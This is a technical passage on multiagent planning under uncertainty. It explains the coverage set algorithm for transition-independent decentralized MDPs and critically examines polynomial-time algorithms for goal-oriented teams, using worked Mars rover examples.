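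## How does the coverage set algorithm find an optimal joint policy?

Finding an optimal joint policy is NP-complete even when transitions and observations are independent, and trying every joint policy is infeasible for all but the smallest problems. A rover with 50 local states and two actions in each has 2⁵⁰ policies, about a quadrillion, and two such rovers have 2¹⁰⁰ joint policies.

The coverage set algorithm solves many problems of this size exactly. Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues introduced it for two agents in *Transition-Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (2003) and extended it to any number of agents in a 2004 paper. In 2004, Goldman and Zilberstein knew of only one other exact algorithm for decentralised control, a dynamic programming method for general Dec-POMDPs.

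The algorithm works well when the agents' rewards depend on each other through only a few shared tasks. Two rovers may each face dozens of decisions, but to plan, rover 1 needs to know only the probability that rover 2's policy completes each shared task.

### Rovers with sites in common

In the main example of Becker and colleagues, three rovers explore neighbouring regions of Mars. Ground control sends them their plans and then has no contact with them until the mission period ends, and the rovers cannot contact each other. Each site x takes a certain time to study and yields data worth r(x). A rover can travel to another site or collect data where it is, and its local state includes a record of the sites it has finished.

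Three of the seven sites lie on a border, so two rovers can visit each of them:

| Site | Rovers that can visit | Value if one collects | Value if both collect | Difference from the sum of local rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 5 | 15 | +5 |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | 9 | 9 | −9 |
| 5 | 2 and 3 | 8 | 12 | −4 |

Each rover receives the full local reward r(x) wherever it collects, and the last column gives the correction to the team's total. For example, two rovers that collect at site 5 receive 8 each, but the second set of data is worth only half as much as the first, so 4 is subtracted from the team's total.

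### Events and the joint reward structure

To describe such corrections in general, we need to define what it means to complete a task. A primitive event is a triple (ŝᵢ, aᵢ, ŝᵢ′) of a local state, an action and the resulting local state. An event is a set of primitive events, and it occurs if at least one of them does. The event "Rover 3 collects data at site 5" contains many primitive events, because the local state includes the time left and the rover could start collecting at many different times.

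An event is proper if each of its primitive events can occur at most once in a run and no two of them can occur in the same run. A proper event therefore occurs at most once per run. In the rover problem, the clock prevents a primitive event from repeating, and the record of finished sites prevents a rover from collecting at the same site twice.

A joint reward structure ρ is a list of constraints. Constraint k names two or more agents, a proper event for each of them, and a number cₖ. If all the named events occur during a run, at whatever times, the team receives cₖ on top of the local rewards. Writing Eₓⁱ for the event that rover i collects at site x, the rovers have

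ρ = [(E₂¹, E₂², 5), (E₄¹, E₄³, −9), (E₅², E₅³, −4)].

The probability of a proper event under a policy is the sum of the probabilities of its primitive events, since no two of them can occur together. For independent agents these probabilities multiply, so the global value of a joint policy is

GV(π₁, …, πₙ) = Σᵢ Vᵢ(πᵢ) + Σₖ cₖ · Πᵢ P(Eₖⁱ | πᵢ),

where Vᵢ(πᵢ) is agent i's expected total local reward and the product covers the agents named in constraint k. If rover 2 collects at site 5 with probability 0.5 and rover 3 does so with probability 0.6, the penalty there costs the team 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 on average.

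Grouping primitive events also makes the problem much smaller. In *A Bilinear Programming Approach for Multiagent Planning*, Petrik and Zilberstein (2014) consider a rover with six sites, 15 units of time and two actions. Listing the probability of each action in each local state requires 6 × 15 × 2 = 180 numbers, while using events requires only one number for each shared site.

Becker and colleagues show that many other rewards fit this format if the local states include a little more information. If a bonus depends on an agent doing at least one of several things, one extra bit can record the first time it does any of them. A counter with about log m bits handles a bonus for doing something m times. If three agents earn a bonus c when exactly two of them succeed, we can give a reward of c for each pair that succeeds and add −3c if all three do. This requires four constraints and no extra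 bits.

Rewards that depend on the order of events need more constraints. A bonus for agent 1 finishing a task before agent 2 does another requires a separate constraint for each time at which agent 1 might finish, so a single rule over ten time steps becomes ten constraints. The order may affect only the reward. If agent 1's work shortened agent 2's task, the transitions would no longer be independent, and the problem would belong to the class with event-driven transitions.

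### Reducing the partner's policy to a few numbers

Consider two agents and fix agent 2's policy π₂. Its influence on agent 1's choice is fully described by the vector

x = (P(E₁² | π₂), …, P(Eₖ² | π₂)),

with one probability for each of the k constraints. Becker and colleagues call the set of all such vectors, [0, 1]ᵏ, the parameter space. If two policies of agent 2 give the same x, agent 1 has the same best responses to both, however different they are in other ways.

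As before, fixing the partner's policy leaves agent 1 with an ordinary MDP that has the same transitions but adjusted rewards. In this augmented MDP, whenever a primitive event e occurs, agent 1 receives

R₁′(e) = R₁(e) + Σ xⱼcⱼ, summed over the constraints j whose event for agent 1 contains e.

For example, if rover 2 has a 50% chance of collecting at site 5, rover 3's reward for collecting there in its augmented MDP falls by 0.5 × 4 = 2, from 8 to 6.

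Because each event occurs at most once, the expected adjustment for constraint j is xⱼcⱼ multiplied by the probability that agent 1 does its part. The value of π₁ in the augmented MDP is therefore

V₁ˣ(π₁) = V₁(π₁) + Σⱼ cⱼ · xⱼ · P(Eⱼ¹ | π₁).

The value of agent 1's policy in the augmented MDP is its local value plus the whole joint reward. Adding agent 2's local value V₂(π₂) gives the global value, and since V₂(π₂) does not depend on agent 1, an optimal policy for the augmented MDP is a best response to π₂. The events have to be proper because, if an event could occur twice in a run, the augmented MDP would count a penalty twice that the team incurs only once.

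### Policies as lines and planes

For any fixed policy π₁, V₁ˣ(π₁) is linear in x, so its graph is a line with one constraint, a plane with two, and a hyperplane in k + 1 dimensions with k. At each x, the best response is the policy whose hyperplane is highest. The highest parts of the hyperplanes form a convex surface with flat pieces, and the policies that form this surface make up the optimal coverage set. The parameter space contains infinitely many points, but there are only finitely many policies, and usually few of them are in the coverage set.

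Take two rovers that share one site, with a penalty of c = −4 if both collect there. Suppose each rover has the following three policies:

| Policy | Local value | Probability of collecting at the shared site | Value in the augmented MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct: go straight to the shared site | 7 | 0.8 | 7 − 3.2x |
| opportunistic: go there if earlier work finishes quickly | 6 | 0.3 | 6 − 1.2x |
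| avoiding: never go there | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The algorithm does not start with such a list. It discovers policies by solving augmented MDPs at well-chosen values of x, beginning with the ends of the interval:

| x | Direct | Opportunistic | Avoiding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 6 | 5 | finds the direct policy |
| 1 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5 | finds the avoiding policy |
| 0.625 | 5 | 5.25 | 5 | finds the opportunistic policy |
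| 0.5 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5 | nothing better than the known policies |
| 0.833 | 4.33 | 5 | 5 | nothing better than the known policies |

The first two solutions give the lines 7 − 3.2x and 5, which cross at x = 0.625. Solving the augmented MDP there gives a third line, which is higher at that point and crosses the other two at x = 0.5 and x = 0.833. No policy does better at either crossing, so the search ends. The direct policy is best up to x = 0.5, the opportunistic policy between x = 0.5 and x = 0.833, and the avoiding policy above x = 0.833.

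The partner in this example cannot reach x = 0.833, because even its direct policy collects at the site with probability only 0.8. The avoiding policy is therefore never the best response to a real policy, but it is still in the coverage set because the algorithm searches the whole parameter space, including points that no partner can produce. Petrik and Zilberstein later found that leaving out unreachable points speeds up their method.

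Breakpoints also show when news about a partner would change an agent's best policy. A rover following the direct policy has no reason to switch policies if its partner's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.45, but it does if the probability rises to 0.55. Becker and colleagues suggest using the coverage set in this way to decide what agents should tell each other when communication is possible but costly.

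With two constraints, the algorithm starts at the four corners of a square and then searches for points where three planes meet, including the vertical planes above the square's edges. In an example from the 2004 paper, the final surface consists of six planes. These and the four boundary planes form 120 groups of three, but only 14 intersection points lie on the visible surface. The program can discard the others without solving an MDP because they are outside the square or below a known plane.

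Exact methods for single-agent POMDPs build a similar surface over belief states, but there is no efficient way to find the best action at a chosen belief. In the coverage set algorithm, each point of the parameter space gives an ordinary MDP, so the algorithm can simply compute the best policy at that point.

### Why checking the corners is enough

Suppose the algorithm has checked every corner of the surface formed by the known policies and found no policy that does better at any of them. Each flat piece of the surface belongs to some known policy π. For any other policy π′, the difference V₁ˣ(π′) − V₁ˣ(π) is linear in x and at most 0 at every corner of the piece. Any other point of the piece is a weighted average of its corners, so by linearity the difference is at most 0 there too. Therefore π′ cannot rise above the surface anywhere, and the known policies include a best response to every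 x.

The search also has to end, because every round except the last adds a new policy and an agent has only finitely many.

One step remains. For each policy in agent 1's coverage set, the algorithm calculates the corresponding event probabilities, solves agent 2's augmented MDP, and keeps the pair with the highest global value. In the example this gives:

| Rover 1's policy | x for rover 2 | Rover 2's best response | Global value |
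|---|---|---|---|
| direct | 0.8 | opportunistic, worth 5.04 | 7 + 5.04 = 12.04 |
| opportunistic | 0.3 | direct, worth 6.04 | 6 + 6.04 = 12.04 |
| avoiding | 0 | direct, worth 7 | 5 + 7 = 12 |

One rover should therefore go straight to the shared site, and the other should go only if its earlier work finishes quickly. If both ignored the penalty and took the direct policy, the team would get only 14 − 4 × 0.64 = 11.44.

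The best of these pairs is always optimal. Let (π₁*, π₂*) be an optimal joint policy and x* the vector of event probabilities for π₂*. The coverage set contains a policy π₁ that is at least as good as π₁* at x*, so (π₁, π₂*) is optimal too. The algorithm pairs π₁ with a best response, which cannot do worse than π₂*, so that pair is also optimal.

Becker and colleagues conclude in their proof that the pairs include every Nash equilibrium, a joint policy that neither agent can improve by changing only its own policy. If several policies have the same value, the algorithm may leave out some equilibria, but it still finds an optimal pair.

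### Where hill climbing can fail

A simpler method, hill climbing, also uses augmented MDPs. It starts with some policy for agent 2, computes agent 1's best response, then computes agent 2's best response to that, and continues until neither policy changes. The global value never falls, and the process ends at a Nash equilibrium. An optimal joint policy is always an equilibrium, but other equilibria may be worse. On the example above, hill climbing reaches 12.04 starting from any of the three policies.

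Hill climbing can fail when the agents have to change their policies together. Suppose each rover can collect at a private site for a reward of 5 or at a shared site for a reward of 4, and the team earns a bonus of 3 if both choose the shared site. The total is 10 if both work privately, 9 if only one does, and 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 if both go to the shared site. If rover 2 starts at its private site, rover 1's best response is to work privately too. Neither rover can then improve the total by changing its policy alone, so hill climbing stops at 10.

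Restarting from random policies often helps but doesn't guarantee an optimal joint policy. Suppose the road to the shared site has 20 forks, and a wrong turn at any of them leads to the private site. A random policy that picks left or right at each fork reaches the shared site with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, so almost every restart ends at a value of 10 again. The coverage set algorithm solves the augmented MDP at x = 1 at the beginning of its search, where the shared site is worth 4 + 3 = 7 and the private site is worth 5. It therefore immediately finds the policy that leads to a value of 11.

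In their 2003 paper, Becker and colleagues report that hill climbing with random restarts often found the optimal joint policy very quickly. They could confirm this only because they had already computed the optimal values with the exact algorithm. Petrik and Zilberstein also describe alternating best responses as often effective in practice, although they say the method tends to end at a suboptimal solution.

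### What the search costs

Creating an augmented MDP, solving it and computing a single intersection each take polynomial time, but the number of intersections can be very large. With k constraints, k + 1 hyperplanes determine a point on the surface, so a coverage set of N policies gives on the order of Nᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1)! candidates. With N = 200, that is 20,000 candidates for one constraint, 1.3 million for two, 67 million for three and 2.7 billion for four. The running time is polynomial in the size of the coverage set but exponential in the number of constraints.

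The coverage set can grow exponentially. Suppose a rover passes k shared sites and has time to collect at all of them, and each site gives a local reward of 2 and a penalty of 4 if both rovers collect there. Collecting at site j is worthwhile exactly when xⱼ is below 0.5. Each of the 2ᵏ combinations of sites is therefore the only best response in some part of the parameter space, so 20 sites require more than a million policies. Limiting the number of constraints does not guarantee a small coverage set, because the only bound in Becker and colleagues' analysis is the total number of policies.

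The coverage set depends on the size of the joint rewards as well as their number. If we halve the penalty in the three-policy example to −2, the first breakpoint moves from 0.5 to 1, so the direct policy is a best response to every policy the other rover could follow. The optimal plan is then for both rovers to go straight to the shared site, for a value of 14 − 2 × 0.64 = 12.72. Raising the size of a joint reward can only add policies to the coverage set, because it widens the range of adjustments that an agent's best response has to cover.

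Penalties and bonuses can be equally hard to plan for. If a second set of data from a site is worth half as much as the first, a rover's expected value for collecting there falls from r to 0.5r as the probability that its partner also collects there rises from 0 to 1. If each rover instead gets 0.5r locally and the team gets a bonus of 0.5r when both collect, the value rises from 0.5r to r. The range is the same in both cases, so the coverage set is too, although the optimal joint policies usually differ.

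### More than two agents

With n agents, each agent can treat all the others as a single partner. If a constraint involves several other agents, its coordinate in the parameter space is the product of their event probabilities. The number of dimensions depends only on the constraints the agent takes part in. Each pair of the three Mars rovers shares one site, so each rover searches only two dimensions even though ρ has three entries.

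Not every agent needs a coverage set. Once some agents' policies are fixed, the others can choose best responses separately, provided that no two of them share a constraint. Every pair of the three Mars rovers shares a site, so two rovers need coverage sets. If those sets have 100 policies each, the last step goes through 10,000 combinations and solves the third rover's augmented MDP for each one.

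The choice of which agents to compute coverage sets for can greatly affect the amount of computation. Suppose one central rover shares a different site with each of ten others, which share no sites with each other. We could compute a single coverage set for the central rover, but that search has ten dimensions. We could instead run a one-dimensional search for each of the other ten, but if each search finds five policies, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations to compare. Becker and colleagues point out that the smallest suitable group of agents does not always require the least computation, and they leave open how to choose the best group. For the last step, they suggest using methods for distributed constraint optimisation, in which each agent controls one variable and the team maximises a sum of terms that each involve a few variables. Their experiments all use two rovers.

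### Results on random rover problems

The first experiments, from 2003, used 4,208 random problems with two shared sites. Each rover had a 15-hour day and six sites to visit in a fixed order, and chose at each site whether to collect data. At least 70 of each rover's 90 local states were reachable, so a brute-force search would have had to evaluate at least 2⁷⁰ policies. The coverage set algorithm solved an average of 1,963 MDPs per problem.

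Most coverage sets were small. For about 11% of the individual rovers, a single policy was a best response to every policy the other rover could follow, while about 7% had sets of 76 policies or more. Without those large sets, the average size was 13.3. With two agents, the algorithm needs a coverage set for only one of them, so the smaller set determines how hard a problem is. Both rovers had large sets in fewer than 1% of the problems.

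The 2004 experiments used harder problems. Each rover had five sites and ten units of time, which was enough to collect data at about half of the sites on average. This gave 50 local states per rover and 250 world states. A second set of data from a shared site was worth half as much as the first. Becker and colleagues generated 200 random problems and solved each with two, three and four shared sites, giving up whenever a coverage set exceeded 600 policies:

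| Shared sites | Problems solved | Average size of the coverage set | Average number of further MDPs solved to prove the set complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 59 | 282 |
| 3 | 79% | 217 | 6,549 |
| 4 | 76% | 230 | 52,468 |

The averages cover only the solved problems, which excludes any set with more than 600 policies, so the small increase from 217 to 230 understates how fast the sets grow. With four shared sites, the fastest problem had 23 policies in its coverage set and took about 1.5 seconds on a 2.8 GHz Pentium 4. The slowest had 597 and took about four hours. Complete policy search could not have solved any of the four-site problems in the available time.

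### Good answers long before the proof

With four shared sites, the algorithm solved an average of 230 MDPs to find the policies in the coverage set and more than 200 times as many to confirm that none were missing. It found most of the policies early. A policy that is optimal over a large part of the parameter space is likely to be found at one of the first points tested, and in random problems it is also more likely to belong to an optimal joint policy.

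This makes the algorithm useful even when it is stopped early. Whenever the search finds a new policy for agent 1, it can compute agent 2's best response and keep the best pair so far. In nearly every problem, the first pair was worth more than 90% of the optimum. After 1,000 intersections, the algorithm had found an optimal joint policy in 88% of the four-site problems and was within 1% of the optimum in the rest. Completing the search took an average of 18 million intersections.

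These percentages look better than they are, partly because they can be calculated only for problems with a known optimum, which leaves out the 24% of four-site problems that had more than 600 policies. Local rewards also make up most of the total, so even a plan that ignores the other agent can score highly. In the three-policy example, if both rovers ignore the penalty, they still get 11.44 out of 12.04, or 95%.

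The algorithm also gives no estimate of its error while it runs, which limits it in practice. The best pair found after 1,000 intersections may well be optimal, but nobody can tell until the search ends. Petrik and Zilberstein reformulated the problem as a bilinear program. Their method bounds the remaining error at every step, and it solved similar four-site problems about 10,000 times faster.

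## When can agents with a shared goal be planned for in polynomial time?

The coverage set algorithm slows quickly as the number of joint rewards grows. Two rovers that only have to return to the same lander have one joint reward, which they earn if both are there when the mission ends. In 2004, Goldman and Zilberstein proposed polynomial-time algorithms for teams like this, which share a goal and have little else to coordinate. The algorithms are simple, but they are optimal under narrower conditions than their paper states.

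### Costs on the way and a reward at the end

A finite-horizon goal-oriented Dec-MDP is a Dec-MDP with the following features:

- Some states are goals, and at least one of them is within reach of some joint policy.
- The process runs for exactly T steps.
- Every action has a cost, and the team pays for both agents' actions at each step.
- If the system is in a goal state g at time T, the team receives a reward JR(g).

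With independent transitions and observations, a goal is a pair g = (g₁, g₂) with one part for each agent. An agent at its part of a goal has a waiting action, which has zero cost and leaves it where it is. Without this action, a rover that reached the lander early would keep incurring costs until its partner arrived. Costs are uniform if all actions except waiting have the same cost.

The value of a joint policy is then

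V = Σ JR(g) · P(agent 1 ends in g₁) · P(agent 2 ends in g₂) − C₁ − C₂,

where the sum covers all goals and Cᵢ is agent i's expected total cost.

The process continues until time T even if both agents have already arrived. Goldman and Zilberstein explain in their 2003 technical report, *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Agents*, that if the process stopped as soon as both agents reached the goal, an agent that arrived and found it still running would learn that its partner was not there.

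Without independence, Dec-MDPs remain NEXP-complete even when they are goal-oriented. To show this, we add to the tiling quiz a goal that the system reaches only if the agents pass. Every run has the same length, so with uniform costs every run also has the same total cost, and the value of a plan depends only on whether the agents pass.

### One goal, two separate MDPs

According to Goldman and Zilberstein, planning for agents with a shared goal is P-complete if transitions and observations are independent, costs are uniform and there is only one goal. Neither agent can learn anything about the other during the process, and no rewards are available before the goal. They conclude that each agent should minimise its expected cost of reaching its own part of the goal. With uniform costs, this means taking as few steps as possible.

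Their algorithm, Opt1Goal, does this in three steps:

1. It builds an ordinary MDP for agent 1 from that agent's local states, actions and transition probabilities. The agent pays for its actions and receives a local reward GR for reaching g₁.
2. It builds the same kind of MDP for agent 2 and g₂.
3. It solves both by backward computation and returns the two policies as a pair.

The planner has to choose GR, since the original problem contains only a joint reward. Goldman and Zilberstein state that any value works when costs are uniform. The agent should receive GR only once, at time T, but their pseudocode, read literally, awards it again for every step the agent waits at the goal.

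The proof covers only the upper bound, but the lower bound is easy to add. Let agent 2 start at its part of the goal and wait there. Agent 1 can then evaluate a logical circuit by walking from the output back to the inputs, choosing a branch at each OR gate and taking a random one at each AND gate. If only true inputs lead to the goal and all paths are equally long, some policy reaches the goal with certainty exactly when the output is true. Evaluating such circuits is a standard P-complete problem.

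### The cheapest route may not be the surest

The optimality proof for Opt1Goal accounts only for the cost of the journey, but an agent may also fail to arrive. An example that is not in the paper shows why this matters.

Two rovers have T = 10 steps to reach a lander, and every action except waiting costs 1. Each rover can choose between two routes:

- Route A reaches the lander in one step with probability 0.9. Otherwise the rover falls into a trap and pays for all ten steps. The expected cost is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9.
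- Route B takes nine steps and always succeeds, so it costs 9.

Route A is much cheaper, so a planner that minimises expected cost sends both rovers that way. Whether this is optimal depends on the joint reward:

| Routes | Probability that both arrive | Expected total cost | Value if JR = 100 | Value if JR = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both take A | 0.81 | 3.8 | 77.2 | 36.7 |
| one takes A, the other B | 0.9 | 10.9 | 79.1 | 34.1 |
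| both take B | 1 | 18 | 82 | 32 |

With a joint reward of 50, the lowest-cost plan is the best one. With a reward of 100, it is worth 4.8 less than the safe plan. The two plans are equally good at a reward of about 74.7.

The choice of GR matters here too, because route A is optimal in a rover's own MDP only when 0.9 · GR − 1.9 exceeds GR − 9, i.e. when GR is below 71. The correct value of GR is the joint reward multiplied by the probability that the partner arrives, which depends on the partner's policy. If the joint reward is 75 and rover 2 takes route A, the correct value for rover 1 is 67.5, so it should also take A. If rover 2 takes B, the value is 75 and rover 1 should take B. The rovers therefore still have to coordinate, even with a single goal and uniform costs.

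The reasoning behind Opt1Goal is correct if each agent has one local policy with both the lowest expected cost and the highest probability of being at the goal at time T. If the joint reward is positive, no other policy can then improve any term in the formula for V. Robots on a grid meet this condition if every move succeeds with the same probability and a failed move leaves the robot in place. Every route needs at least as many successful moves as the shortest one, so the shortest route is best on both measures.

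The conflict can also arise without traps. Suppose a rover can try to cross a patch of mud, succeeding with probability 0.2 at each attempt, or drive around it in seven steps, which always works. If it keeps trying the mud for up to ten steps, it takes only about 4.5 steps on average, but it arrives with probability 0.89.

When the lowest-cost policy is not the one most likely to reach the goal, the coverage set algorithm can still find an optimal plan, because the problem has only one constraint. However, the number of policies in a coverage set has no general polynomial bound, so Goldman and Zilberstein's proof does not settle the exact complexity of the one-goal class.

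A good approximation is easy to compute, because rover 1 can plan using only the probability that rover 2 arrives. We can try 51 evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, solve rover 1's MDP for each, and compute rover 2's best response to each resulting policy. One of the 51 values is within 0.01 of rover 2's arrival probability in an optimal plan, so the best pair of policies found by solving these 102 MDPs falls short of the optimum by at most 1% of the joint reward.

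### Several places to meet

If the rovers can also meet at other sites, they have to agree on one. OptNGoals, the second algorithm, runs Opt1Goal once for each goal, calculates the value of each resulting pair of policies in the full problem, and keeps the best pair. On a 10 × 10 grid where every cell is a possible meeting place, this means solving 200 single-robot MDPs.

The algorithm assumes that each local position belongs to only one goal. This would not hold if the rovers could also succeed by ending up at two different sites. Goldman and Zilberstein suggest handling such problems by trying all suitable combinations of subsets of local goals, but there can be exponentially many of these.

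OptNGoals considers only policies in which an agent pursues the same goal throughout. But an agent may have reason to change its goal on the way, because it learns where its own moves have taken it, even though it learns nothing about its partner. Goldman and Zilberstein therefore require a condition they call "no benefit to change local goals".

To check the condition, take the best pair that OptNGoals finds and call its target g. In every local state that agent 1 might reach while heading for g, compare two options:

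- Agent 1 continues with its policy for g.
- Agent 1 switches to its policy for some other goal.

The value of each option is the sum of the expected joint rewards from all goals minus agent 1's remaining expected cost. In both cases, agent 2 follows its own policy for g from its start state. The condition holds if continuing is always at least as good as switching, and the same is true with the agents' roles exchanged. A planner can check this efficiently because it requires only polynomially many comparisons.

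An example with two meeting places, a lander and a station, shows how the condition can fail. Meeting at either place adds 20 to the reward, every action except waiting reduces it by 1, and the horizon is 10. Rover 2 starts on a steep slope. Whichever place it aims for, its first step takes it to the lander with probability 0.6 and to the station with probability 0.4, and it can't climb back.

Rover 1 can try to reach the lander in one step, which succeeds with probability 0.5. Otherwise it slides into a gully, from which the lander is six steps away and the station only one. It can also drive into the gully on purpose on its way to the station. The three sensible plans for rover 1 have these values:

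| Rover 1's plan | Probability of meeting | Expected total cost | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| always head for the lander | 0.6 | 5 | 7 |
| always head for the station | 0.4 | 3 | 5 |
| try the lander, but go to the station from the gully | 0.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 |

OptNGoals compares only the first two plans and chooses the lander, provided GR is large enough to make rover 1 climb out of the gully. The condition fails in the gully because switching to the station there is worth 0.4 × 20 − 1 = 7, which is more than the 0.6 × 20 − 6 = 6 from continuing to the lander.

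### When both agents need to switch

The condition covers only changes by one agent at a time. It therefore has the same problem as hill climbing, which can stop at a suboptimal plan when improving it would require the agents to change their policies together.

Suppose two rovers land by parachute and can meet at site X or site Y for a reward of 12. Landing takes one step, and each rover independently lands next to X or Y with equal probability. The nearer site is then one step away and the other is eight steps away. Every step subtracts 1 from the reward, and T = 10.

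If both rovers always go to X, they are certain to meet. Each loses 1 for landing and an average of 4.5 for driving, so the value is 12 − 11 = 1. A rover that lands next to Y still does better by continuing to X, which is worth 12 − 8 = 4, than by switching to Y, which is worth −1 because its partner will be at X. The condition therefore holds, and OptNGoals returns this plan or the equally good plan of always going to Y.

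The rovers do better if each goes to the site nearer to it. They meet only half the time, but each incurs a penalty of only 2, so the value is 6 − 4 = 2. A joint policy can therefore be suboptimal even when no agent can improve it by changing its own policy alone.

Choosing among many meeting places is hard in general, so a cleverer algorithm could not fix this. A logical formula with n variables and m clauses can be encoded as such a problem. Each variable has two sites, one for "true" and one for "false". Rover 1 lands at a variable picked at random and chooses one of its two sites. Rover 2 lands at a clause picked at random and chooses a site that would make the clause true. Both journeys always take two steps, so costs do not affect the choice.

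The rovers meet if they choose the same site. They meet with probability 1/n times the share of clauses for which rover 1's choices agree with rover 2's. This probability reaches 1/n exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the whole formula, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-complete. Solving goal-oriented Dec-MDPs with independent transitions and observations, uniform costs and many goals is therefore NP-complete.

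The problem remains hard even if Goldman and Zilberstein's condition holds. To see this, suppose a meeting at any of the variables' sites gives a reward of n, so that a satisfying assignment gives an expected reward of 1. The rovers can also meet at a safe site, which both can always reach in the same two steps, for a reward of 1 − 1/(2mn). A rover that can't reach the site it is aiming for goes to the safe site instead.

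The argument excludes formulas in which a single true or false value satisfies every clause, since these are easy to recognise. The safe site is then the best single goal, and a rover gains nothing by going elsewhere while its partner goes there, so the condition holds. If the formula is satisfiable, the rovers can do better by using a satisfying assignment. If not, every plan that ever avoids the safe site has an expected reward of at most 1 − 1/(mn), which is less than the reward at the safe site. Deciding whether the safe plan is optimal therefore requires solving the satisfiability problem, so Goldman and Zilberstein's claim that the problem is P-complete under their condition is false unless P = NP.

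Goldman and Zilberstein's 2003 report made a similar claim under different assumptions: the agents can reach some goal with certainty and pay a large penalty if they miss. The claim holds if the penalty is large enough, because an optimal plan must then make success certain. Two independent rovers can be certain to meet only if each is certain where it will end up, so both have to aim for the same site from the start. OptNGoals finds the best such plan if GR is large enough to make each rover choose a sure route. In the parachute example, any penalty above 2 makes a certain meeting at X or Y the best plan. Assuming that a goal can be reached with certainty is restrictive, however, because robots whose moves can always fail have no certain route within a finite horizon.

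Planners can still use exact algorithms for the wider NP-complete class when none of these conditions hold. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* presents an algorithm that builds a joint policy one step at a time. Two partial policies have the same best continuation if they lead to the same probability distribution over system states, so the search can treat them as one. The number of distributions may still be exponential.

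### Goals without independence

Goals don't lower the worst-case complexity of general Dec-POMDPs, but they can still help an algorithm. Many tasks have no natural horizon because they end whenever the team finishes. Amato and Zilberstein (2009), in *Achieving Goals in Decentralized POMDPs*, developed an exact algorithm for such tasks. It mainly assumes that each agent has terminal actions, that the process stops when all agents take one at the same time, and that every other combination of actions has a negative reward.

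These assumptions limit how long an optimal plan can be. Suppose the best possible ending is worth 20, every step before it reduces the total by at least 2, and stopping immediately is worth −15. A plan with 18 steps could be worth 20 − 17 × 2 = −14, but one with 19 steps is worth at most −16, so the team would do better to stop immediately. The formula in the paper gives a limit of 17.5, which wrongly excludes the 18-step plan, so 1 must be added to the formula.

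Like exact dynamic programming for Dec-POMDPs, the algorithm builds and prunes policy trees backwards from the last step, but it allows only terminal actions in the last step and only non-terminal actions before it. Once it reaches the horizon limit, it chooses the best combination of trees of any length.

The limit makes the search finite but not necessarily practical. Even with two terminal actions, one other action and two observations, an agent has about 4.3 billion six-step trees before pruning, and the limit in the example is 18 steps.

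Amato and Zilberstein also considered ending the process at goal states that every agent can observe, instead of with terminal actions. They decided against this because agents with only local information may be unable to estimate the states along the way, which can make reaching the goal unlikely or impossible. They left open whether an algorithm can always find a near-optimal policy in that case without stronger assumptions.

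They also developed an approximate method that allows any rewards and many kinds of goal. It simulates random actions until the team reaches a goal, keeps the runs with the highest rewards, and combines them into a finite-state controller for each agent. It then merges equivalent memory states and searches for better actions and transitions.

On three standard test problems and two versions of a new rover problem, they compared this method with three general algorithms for infinite-horizon Dec-POMDPs:

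| Problem | States | Best general algorithm | Goal-directed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| two agents choosing between doors, one hiding a tiger | 2 | −1.09 in 6,173 s | 5.04 in 75 s |
| meeting on a grid | 16 | 5.66 in 117 s | 5.64 in 4 s |
| pushing boxes | 100 | 54.23 in 1,824 s | 149.85 in 199 s |
| rovers with reliable moves | 256 | 9.64 in 379 s | 26.93 in 491 s |
| rovers whose moves can fail | 256 | 8.12 in 438 s | 21.48 in 956 s |

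The algorithms ran on different machines, so their running times are only roughly comparable, but the differences in value are large. In the rover problem with reliable moves, the method sometimes found the known optimum of 31.38.

These results come without a guarantee. Amato and Zilberstein proved that enough random runs would give a near-optimal policy with high probability, but how many are needed grows exponentially with the number of steps to the goal. For two agents with five actions each and a goal at most five steps away, just one factor in their formula is 25⁸, or about 150 billion. In their experiments, they generated between 500,000 and 5 million runs and kept at most 25 of them.

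Later algorithms did better on some of the same problems without using goals. *Indefinite-Horizon Reachability in Goal-DEC-POMDPs* (Chatterjee and Chmelík, 2016) lists results for FB-HSVI, a general solver from 2013. It reached 13.5 on the tiger problem in 6 seconds and 199.4 on the box problem in about 15 seconds. The large advantage in 2009 was therefore due to the weakness of general algorithms then, as well as the usefulness of goals.

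Chatterjee and Chmelík's method minimises the expected cost of reaching a goal with probability 1. They assume that the goal is reachable from every state, which excludes traps, and they set no deadline. If the agents are also independent and have just one goal, they can all be certain of reaching it eventually, so they need not trade a lower cost against a better chance of arriving. Each agent can therefore plan alone to minimise its own cost.

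Without independence, the method improves one agent's policy at a time and can't guarantee an optimal result. In a maze with 1,569 states, it lowered the expected cost from 98.2 for random actions to 5.5 in about 79 minutes. On the 2009 rover problem it improved on random actions by only 5% in about 40 minutes.

Leaving out the probabilities does not make the general problem much easier either. Brafman, Shani and Zilberstein (2013) introduced a version of the Dec-POMDP that specifies only which outcomes are possible, in *Qualitative Planning under Partial Observability in Multi-Agent Domains*, and found that its worst-case complexity is similar to the original's. Beutner and Finkbeiner (2024) use this model in *Non-Deterministic Planning for Hyperproperty Verification* to check properties that compare several runs of a system. They distinguish weak plans, which reach a goal if the outcomes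 are favourable, from strong plans, which reach it within a fixed number of steps whatever happens.

Free waiting is another assumption that matters. If two rovers each pass through a site at step 1 or step 2 with equal probability, both are certain to visit it, but they are there together only half the time. *Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (Pontiggia, Macák et al., 2025) tests its planner on meeting problems in which robots can't stop at the target and each action carries a small risk of permanent failure, so delays make failure more likely. On a 19 × 11 grid, robots using the best memoryless policies found met with probability 0.29. One bit of memory per robot raised this to 0.56, close to the upper bound of 0.57 for a controller that sees both robots. A memoryless robot must do the same thing every time it enters a cell, but one bit lets it take a detour once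 and arrive later.

Pontiggia and colleagues also proved that planning for total reward over an infinite horizon is undecidable even if every agent observes its own local state. Their construction includes a component that responds to the other agents' actions, so its transitions are not independent.

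## What happens when agents affect each other only slightly?

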